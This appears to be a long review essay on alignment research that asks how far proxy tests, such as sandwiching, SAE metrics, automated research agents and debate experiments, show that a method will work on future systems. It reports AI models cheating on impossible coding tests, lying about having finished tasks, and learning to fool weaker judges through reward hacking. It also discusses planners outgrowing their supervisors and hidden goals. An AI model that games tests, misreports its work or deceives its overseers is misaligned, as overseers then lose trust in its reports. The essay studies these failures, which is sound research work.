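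Alfour then described a supervisor, made up of people assisted by AI, that can judge plans reaching one day ahead. The AI it supervises becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful long-term plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano answered that Alfour hadn't explained how the planner gained this ability. In the scheme Christiano had in mind, the planner and the supervising AI share one network and learn from the same data, so he asked what would improve the planner without also improving the supervisor. Alfour suggested that the planner would gradually become part of a larger system of tools and other programs, and that the supervisor wouldn't be able to see much of that system's thinking.

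The two agreed that this was a crux. Christiano conceded that the techniques he had been defending, such as RLHF and interpretability, would not help much with a larger system of that kind. He thought well-aligned AI systems would be better able than people to handle the problem when it became serious. His answer about proxy tests works for any method whose weak point researchers can state, because they can keep testing that weak point as models improve, but it works less well for a method that depends on something nobody has noticed.

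Christiano himself described one way a proxy could give a false pass. Researchers might give a model an artificially weak overseer to study whether it would overpower its overseer. If they have trained the model on the judgements of real people, it may behave well up to the human level of oversight and fail only beyond it, so the experiment would not reveal the failure. This is hard to avoid with language models, because their training text contains so much human judgement. Sandwiching has the same problem, since it uses non-experts as weak overseers of a model trained on experts' writing.

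Alfour also expected that when a method failed a test, people would dismiss the bad behaviour in the laboratory because the deployed system was not dangerous. Christiano thought the leading AI companies would take it seriously if models overpowered weak overseers without warning and other tests suggested that a real attempt could succeed. If Alfour is right, proxy tests might not work even as filters, because developers would trust the passes and explain away the failures.

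### Wrong safety assessments without sabotage

Yudkowsky, Soares and Alfour's arguments all depend on the assumption that future systems will differ sharply from the ones researchers can test. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how false confidence could arise without a sudden change or an AI system that is trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each generation of agents helps people to produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case in which the assessment is wrong and everyone believes it. The research might also fail to find a way of aligning the next agent,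 but then people would know they had failed.

The error can enter when someone interprets a proxy result. The evidence will come from honesty tests, model organisms and readings of models' internals, and a person or an agent has to judge how far each result applies to a new and more capable system. Experts have no clear criteria for scoring such judgements, and human opinion about them is systematically flawed. An agent that learns from human opinion will learn the flaws too. A sound experiment with accurate results can therefore lead to a false conclusion. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent can become very good at predicting them without getting any closer to designing such experiments.

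Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training favours work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. This is Wentworth's point about RLHF, applied to the research meant to detect the problem. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read, and their errors may be correlated. Eventually they may invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect all later research that tried to improve the score.

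Some of this already happens on tasks where people can check the results. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Developers could recognise these results as false because they knew no solution existed, but they will not know the answer in advance when they assess whether a new agent is safe.

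Scientists usually recover from errors of judgement because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and the delay had done no great harm. In alignment, developers may discover that an assessment was overconfident when a system they have already deployed behaves harmfully. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before anyone depends on them.

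The argument is weaker for early generations of agents. If people wrongly approve a fairly weak agent, it may misbehave in ways they can survive and learn from. The danger is greatest if agents become capable of catastrophic harm before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues also don't want to give up proxies. Most of the projects they propose need a proxy with known answers, such as a sandwiching task or a research problem whose solution appeared only after the model's training cutoff.

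### Deciding whether to deploy

Defenders of proxy tests can reply that developers who treat a pass as proof are at fault for misreading the test. Burns and colleagues, for example, warned against reading their results that way. Defenders can add that developers would be no more cautious without proxy tests, because they would judge a model by how it behaves in ordinary use. That is also a proxy, but nobody designed it or wrote down its disanalogies. A company with no formal tests could easily become very confident after a year of satisfied customers.

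Some checks could also remain after models surpass the best people. Cotra suggests giving experts and ordinary people the best available assistance and using each group to train a model. If a model can pick stocks better than any hedge fund analyst, for example, researchers could check whether a model trained by assisted members of the public behaves much like one trained by assisted analysts. They could also compare it with a model trained on which stocks actually rose over a year. These comparisons would test oversight beyond the level of any unaided person. But two groups that use the same tools may make the same mistakes, and Cotra expects that sufficiently capable systems could tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure outcomes.

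These replies are a fair defence of running the tests, but they leave open what a developer should do with a system that has passed them. Suppose a company will deploy a system only if it is at least 99% sure that its alignment method works. By the inequality above, even a perfect test on today's models can justify deployment only if the company is already 99% sure that a method that avoids today's failures will also avoid later ones. Neither the test nor a careful reading of its result can provide that confidence.

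Much therefore depends on what the company does when it has no failed test and no other strong evidence. A company that deploys unless a test fails will treat each pass as permission, whatever caveats the researchers attached. If it instead waits for positive evidence of safety, it may wait a long time while its competitors catch up. In 2022, Yudkowsky guessed that five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and Christiano, in his discussion with Alfour, guessed that concern about risks that looked significant but subtle would delay AI development by three to six months. A company that expects to have only a few months will probably have to decide before anyone has found a way to test for the later failures.

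## The case that proxies pull research toward what they can measure

Somebody has to look for ways to test for those later failures, and for methods that would prevent them. Some critics of proxy tasks doubt that enough people will. Their *steering argument* is that researchers, funding and publications go to problems that come with a score, which leaves other problems neglected however important they are.

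### How a score attracts people

A PhD student who picks a problem with a benchmark can find out within days whether her idea helps. Reviewers can compare her score with earlier ones, and a funder who doesn't follow the details can see that it went up. If she instead studies how an AI system's goals might change once it can reflect on them, she may work for a year and have nothing that anyone can check. So she may choose the first problem even if she believes the second matters more.

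Small differences of this kind add up. Suppose 100 researchers divide equally between a problem with a score and a problem without one. Each year, 60% of those on the scored problem get a publishable result, against 20% of the others. Researchers with a result stay and take on one student each, and the rest leave the field. After one year there are 60 people on the scored problem and 20 on the other, and after three years about 86 and 3. The unscored problem's share has fallen from half to under 4%, although nobody has misread a result or changed their mind about what matters. (These numbers are made up.)

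Some of this drift may be sensible. If people really learn three times as much per year on the scored problem, more of them should work on it. The drift does harm if the score makes results easier to publish without making them more valuable. It also does harm if a safe system needs both problems solved, because then 86 people on the scored problem and 3 on the other is a poor division, even if progress on the scored one is faster.

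The steering argument would hold even if everyone interpreted every pass correctly. Careful interpretation can protect developers from false confidence, but it can't produce methods that nobody worked on. In the earlier filter example, 5 of 100 candidate methods would work on the target, and a pass raised a method's chance of working to about 14%. If researchers mostly propose methods suited to problems with scores, perhaps only 1 in 100 would work. A pass on the same test, with the same error rates, would then raise a method's chance to only about 3%.

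### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability provides an unusually well-documented case. At each step of its work, a language model produces a list of thousands of activations, and a single number in the list rarely stands for one recognisable thing. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small additional network that re-describes the list using a much longer dictionary of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept that people can recognise. In its simplest form, an SAE takes activations x and computes

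f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f holds the strengths of the features, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A higher λ gives a sparser description, which is easier to read but usually less accurate.

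Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping that they would make any activation readable. It judged progress mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, so one SAE counted as better than another if it reconstructed the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Researchers could also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model became at predicting text. The team found designs that scored better on these measures, and the technique still worked on the largest models.

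A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely, and the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. The team later judged that it had learned little about its original hope in the six months after Anthropic's first influential SAE paper, published in October 2023.

The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. One was probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. The team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on data unlike its training data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. When Anthropic's researchers later suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, SAEs did no better than the simple subtraction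 described earlier. In 2025 the DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs. It didn't think they were useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them, though it still thought them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a particular person.

This case supports both sides. Skilled people spent months on a measure that was easy to improve, and this could have happened even if none of them believed that a low reconstruction error made a model safe. But the team discovered its mistake by using better proxies, and doubts it could have reached a confident conclusion without them. A team that distrusted all scores would have had even less reason to stop.

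The better proxies may have been biased too. In probing, unlearning and suppressing test awareness, the researcher knows beforehand which concept to look for. That makes the task easy to score, but it also favours simple methods that start from labelled examples. SAEs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, a situation that is harder to turn into a test. Researchers at Anthropic did build one, though. One group trained a hidden goal into a model, and other groups who had not been told the goal tried to find it. Such an exercise takes far more work than scoring a classifier. The investigators also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of their success came from a clever search through text.

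### Whether researchers still aim at the whole problem

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it was giving up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning. The team chose projects by asking how each would help with advanced AI, preferably within about ten years. Ngo thought that this habit steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

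Ngo also complained more broadly that much of the field no longer even tries to do the kind of work that could solve alignment. When questioned, he said he mainly meant work that is useful mostly for persuading politicians and company leaders. He considered DeepMind's plan more principled than that, but still worried that it would drift toward the same kind of work. A project to stop models from behaving differently when tested could become part of a fix, or it could end up supplying striking evidence for memos.

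Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that would let people know in advance if it had succeeded. He accepts that engineering approaches might reduce the risk from AI, but thinks this would take luck and that they can also do harm.

Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from the incremental approaches Ngo distrusts. He listed several that could prevent a catastrophe, including reading models' written reasoning and *AI control*, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. He also argued that if the chance of success is neither very high nor very low, many different improvements should be able to raise it. Ngo put the chance of disaster below half, and Shah argued that it would take an unusual view of the situation to believe that and also think engineering is nearly useless.

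Shah granted that his approaches might solve the problem without anyone being able to tell in advance that they would. This seems to be where he and Ngo really disagree. If developers will deploy powerful systems whatever the evidence, an unproven safeguard is well worth having. It is not enough for the cautious company in the previous section, which waits until it is 99% sure, and the kind of understanding Ngo wants would be worth much more to that company.

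Ngo's objection applies to any choice of projects by expected impact, with or without a score. It applies to proxy tasks because a researcher who can't say what her work will lead to will also struggle to name a task that would show its value. DeepMind's team tries to leave room for such work by letting researchers choose the task after they have found something. A successful prediction about what a model will do can count. Darwin could eventually have met that standard, but probably not within two weeks, when the team likes to check for progress. The team accepts that some areas need longer. It also says that worries like Ngo's might be right, and that part of the field should pursue undirected work.

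Another commenter asked whether curiosity deserved so much trust, given that it had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside for more measurable results when it turned to scaling up deep learning. If he is right, AI is a large example of measurement shaping the direction of research, though he admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. The example is also awkward for critics of measurement, because the field became very good at producing capable systems by pursuing benchmarks.

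### When every method scores zero

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying to understand neural networks completely, a goal that DeepMind's team had set aside. He reasons that someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. He compares the alternative to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. He also expects full understanding to help settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

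Gao still thinks a field needs good feedback to make progress, and that ambitious interpretability has it. Researchers can explain in words when a feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can also test a proposed *circuit*, the part of a network that supposedly carries out some task, by disrupting everything the explanation treats as irrelevant.

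Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move gradually to stricter ones. Gao thinks they have little incentive to make that move, because a paper that explains a behaviour no more impressive than the last paper's, but under a stricter test, looks like little progress. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

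Researchers in ambitious interpretability have scores to work with, but they can still be drawn to the ones that make their work look good. A test that every method fails can't help them choose between methods, however well it represents the target.

Gao has tried to make the tests stricter in his own work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most connections are zero, then cut away everything a given task didn't need. A well-known 2022 analysis had explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. By Gao's account, the sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, his team fixed everything outside it at its average value over general text,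 which is a harder test than using averages over examples of the task.

Even this test may be too lenient. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the computations the models perform. A circuit can be simple, readable and able to do the task without being how the model does it. Proxies can therefore also mislead research that aims at understanding.

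One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that complete understanding is unattainable, because being certain of even one answer about a network would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. He saw little reason to call the work ambitious if the goal is only a more reliable answer, though he wanted it to continue. A more favourable commenter argued that the pragmatic approach is limited because developers who select or train models using a signal from an interpretability tool encourage models that hide whatever the tool detects. That commenter thought "promising" should include research that might take ten years and a lot of AI labour, even if it looks very limited now.

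*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes tools that use one AI model to describe another's activations in words. Such a tool might report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the model's activations contain no such reasoning. The post accepts that these tools may be useful, but asks researchers to be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or to improve a metric.

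### AI agents make scored research cheap

Automated research could make the pull of scores much stronger. An AI agent can test one idea after another all day, as Anthropic's agents did in the weak-to-strong setup, but only if it has a way to get results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They chose such problems partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, unlike for scalable oversight.

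For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to fix it in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. The agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another model read their code to enforce this.

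Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. This is the PGR formula, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score as the ceiling. They combined the results with a geometric mean and set the total to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

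The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations, where another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour, the fixed models did better than the originals on almost every problem. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of their benchmarks. But when they had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalize.

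For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better. Perhaps more surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

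In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the same ten problems.

The stated limits closely fit the argument that proxies steer research toward what they can measure. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to seem worth benchmarking, so the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Other failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

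The agents' choice of methods was narrow too. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own corrected answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. Both choices followed the dominant literature. Chen and colleagues then ran agents that could submit only methods another model judged to be novel. These methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the longer conversations the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The narrow choice of methods did not lower the agents' benchmark scores, but it might hurt on a problem whose solution lies outside the existing literature.

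The pull could become strong because agents are cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost less than $1,000 for 48 hours, not counting the GPUs. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. A funder who wants visible progress will find the agents hard to resist. But cheap labour on scored problems could also free people to work on problems without scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. Someone who builds a good benchmark for a neglected failure might then get that failure fixed within days, provided people have seen it or can predict it well enough to write a test.

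### Choosing research without a score

If scores distort the choice of research, people could rely on judgement instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models can make such judgements about safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that a researcher preferred.

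The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would score 77%. All the other models scored within the range that chance could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the remaining 18 right. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

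The 77% figure for human agreement covers only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and rated them at least two points apart. Before discussion, and without any such selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues found that people disagreed most often because they had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or because they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In about a sixth of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

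The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Longer study might well improve agreement, but agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. *TASTE* is itself a proxy for good judgement. It keeps only clear preferences, so it leaves out the proposals that divide experts, which might include some of the most original.

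*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gave six models the literature on four research areas up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. A model that proposed excellent work on a neglected problem would score badly by this standard, since nobody had published on it. *IdeaTaste* partly checked for this by asking experts to review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts rated ideas that no human paper shared lowest, which suggests that these were weak ideas and not missed opportunities, though the experts could share their field's blind spots.

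Replacing scores with unaided judgement would therefore be a poor way to stop proxies from steering research. People or models choosing between proposals would often do little better than chance, and they would be less likely to notice. The SAE case suggests the more modest remedy of keeping the scores but regularly asking what an improvement would let anyone do.

### Where researchers actually work

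The steering argument is about how people distribute themselves across problems, and there is little data on this. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on the approach DeepMind's team recommends. This rough figure covers one agenda in one year and doesn't show where those people came from or what they would otherwise be doing.

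The two sides disagree about which way the field leans. Ngo thinks too few people pursue fundamental understanding. DeepMind's team thinks there is too much curiosity-driven work, at least in interpretability, because researchers enjoy it. Both views are impressions. One commenter on the team's announcement blamed interpretability's long popularity on the field's admiration for a few brilliant people. If so, admiration steered research without any proxy score.

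None of this evidence isolates the effect of proxies. To do that, someone could follow similar problems, some of which gain a benchmark, and compare how many people and papers each attracts before and after the benchmarks appear. That comparison could still overstate the effect, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for problems that are already becoming popular.

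## Does failing a proxy test rule a method out?

People who distrust passing results, or who worry about which problems get a score, can still agree that researchers should drop methods that fail. This assumes that a method able to solve the target problem would also pass the proxy test. Several methods have failed one test and done well in another, which provides some evidence about when and why this assumption is false.

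### What a failed test refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction, they also need other assumptions, such as assumptions about how their instruments work. If the prediction is wrong, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general, and philosophers call it the *Duhem–Quine thesis*.

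To predict that an alignment method will pass a proxy test, researchers have to assume that it would work on the target and also that:

1. they have implemented it properly;
2. their models are capable enough to carry it out;
3. the proxy is no harder than the target in any other respect that matters to the method;
4. the score measures what they care about.

If the method fails, at least one of these five assumptions is false. It may be the one about the method, but a sound method can also fail because of any of the other four. (Weak models are really one way for a proxy to be too hard. They deserve their own line because the remedy is different: researchers can redesign a test today, but they may have to wait for better models.)

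Blaming a failed test on one of these other assumptions is sometimes correct. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later blamed another unknown planet, Vulcan, for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, because this time the fault was in Newton's theory, as Einstein showed in 1915. Both explanations were reasonable when Le Verrier proposed them, and astronomers could test both by looking for a planet in a particular place. A researcher who blames a failed test on weak models should likewise be able to predict what will happen when the models get stronger.

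### Debate about short stories

Debate probably has the best-documented history of failing a proxy test. Its supporters hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would let a judge who knows less than the debaters still find the truth.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version of debate. They used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, each with one right and one wrong answer. Freelance writers who had read a story argued for one of the answers in up to 500 characters, backed by one to three quotes, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. With only the story, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the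 wrong answer. Adding the quotes raised this to between 72% and 74%, but adding the arguments as well didn't improve it further, with judges right 68% to 72% of the time.

In that experiment the two writers never answered each other, which may be much of the point of a debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the team's second experiment, which added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the better half of the judges and gave them five minutes. Judges who saw the story and quotes were right about 75% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 73% of the time, and 72% after reading the counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. Two people who rated a sample of the arguments gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result.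 Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result with questions from the same collection in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Instead of the story, judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. For comparison, other sessions used *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

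Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated quotes it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). If the team had run only this half of the experiment, they would have seen debate fail again. They suspected that the model wasn't yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that they hadn't put enough work into its instructions.

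One of these suspicions was probably right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument, and had a model choose the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Because the study changed both the debater and the way of getting arguments from it, the result doesn't show which had been the problem.

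| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge saw of the story | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | All of it, for 90 seconds | 72–74% (story and quotes) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | All of it, for 5 minutes | 75% (story and quotes) | 72–73% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotes only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
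| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotes only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotes only | 60% (no help), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotes only | 48% (no help), 54% (consultancy) | 76% |

### What changed between the failures and the successes

Michael and colleagues list three main differences from the 2022 experiments. Their debates could go on as long as the judge liked, and judges could question the debaters but couldn't read the story. They warn that the absolute accuracies are not comparable.

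Later results suggest that the hidden story mattered most. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or only read a finished transcript. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cut debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant effect, but their judges were models, and people may still benefit from a longer debate. In the 2023 experiment, human judges had stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong.

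The comparison had changed too. In 2022, debate had to beat judges who had the story and the relevant quotes. In 2023, it had to beat a consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. Debate could easily beat that consultant without beating the 2022 judges.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone on nine tasks, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, though they call consultancy a weak baseline. On the three tasks where only the debaters could read an article, debate also beat a judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. Every judge did better still when given the article. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant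 gain, and the weakest judge did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, though this is little evidence about overseeing a stronger model.

It is therefore probably true, as the 2022 experiments found, that people who can look up the evidence gain little from hearing others argue about it. But the experiments didn't show that debate can't help anyone oversee a more knowledgeable system, and Parrish and colleagues said after the first one that it was not strong evidence against debate in general. In terms of the five assumptions, the proxy was too hard, because the judges already had most of what a debater could give them.

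It's unclear which version is closer to the target problem. Someone overseeing an AI system that has written a million lines of code can open every file, like the judges in 2022. But she can't understand most of the code, so in practice she may be more like a judge who can't read the story. The later design is also unrealistic, because a genuine quote often settles the question. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

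### Debate in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments rely less on hidden texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. These judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views, but those with mainstream views gained more.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no secret source. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, but did not improve after a consultancy. They started below chance because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold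 a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 58% is still poor for questions with two possible answers. Weaker AI models improved less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the paper's version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic argues that the solution is right or wrong, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the solver. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right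 answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. There, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

Only the three most capable pairings succeeded, so a team that only had the other two would have concluded that debate is useless. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule and that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general capability.

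They also found that rebuttals added nothing once the judge had heard one independent critique. Results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggest something similar. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 82.2% after "double consultancy", compared with 73.5% after a single consultancy. Rebuttals did help, however, when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When they made the judge weaker still, the model learned to fool it sooner, and an extra round of debate made up for this.

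Their main experiment also shows how easily a good method can fail when it is implemented poorly. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two. In preliminary runs, however, the critic's comments kept getting longer, and it won nearly every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words fixed this. If the team had stopped after the preliminary runs, they could have reported that training with debate makes the judge worse.

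Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge. They think debate training is likely to produce this outcome unless developers restrict the players. The drawback of the word limit is that some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. A defender of debate can reasonably say that the preliminary failure came from the implementation, but she should expect to need other fixes on harder tasks.

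### Methods that need a larger model

Some methods that fail in small models work in large ones. Burns and colleagues found this with *few-shot prompting*, which gives a model a handful of worked examples in its instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. On seven of their language tasks, they showed the strong model (the student) five examples labelled by the weak one. Small students did much worse than with plain fine-tuning on weak labels. The largest students did as well or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. A researcher with only the small models would have discarded few-shot prompting.

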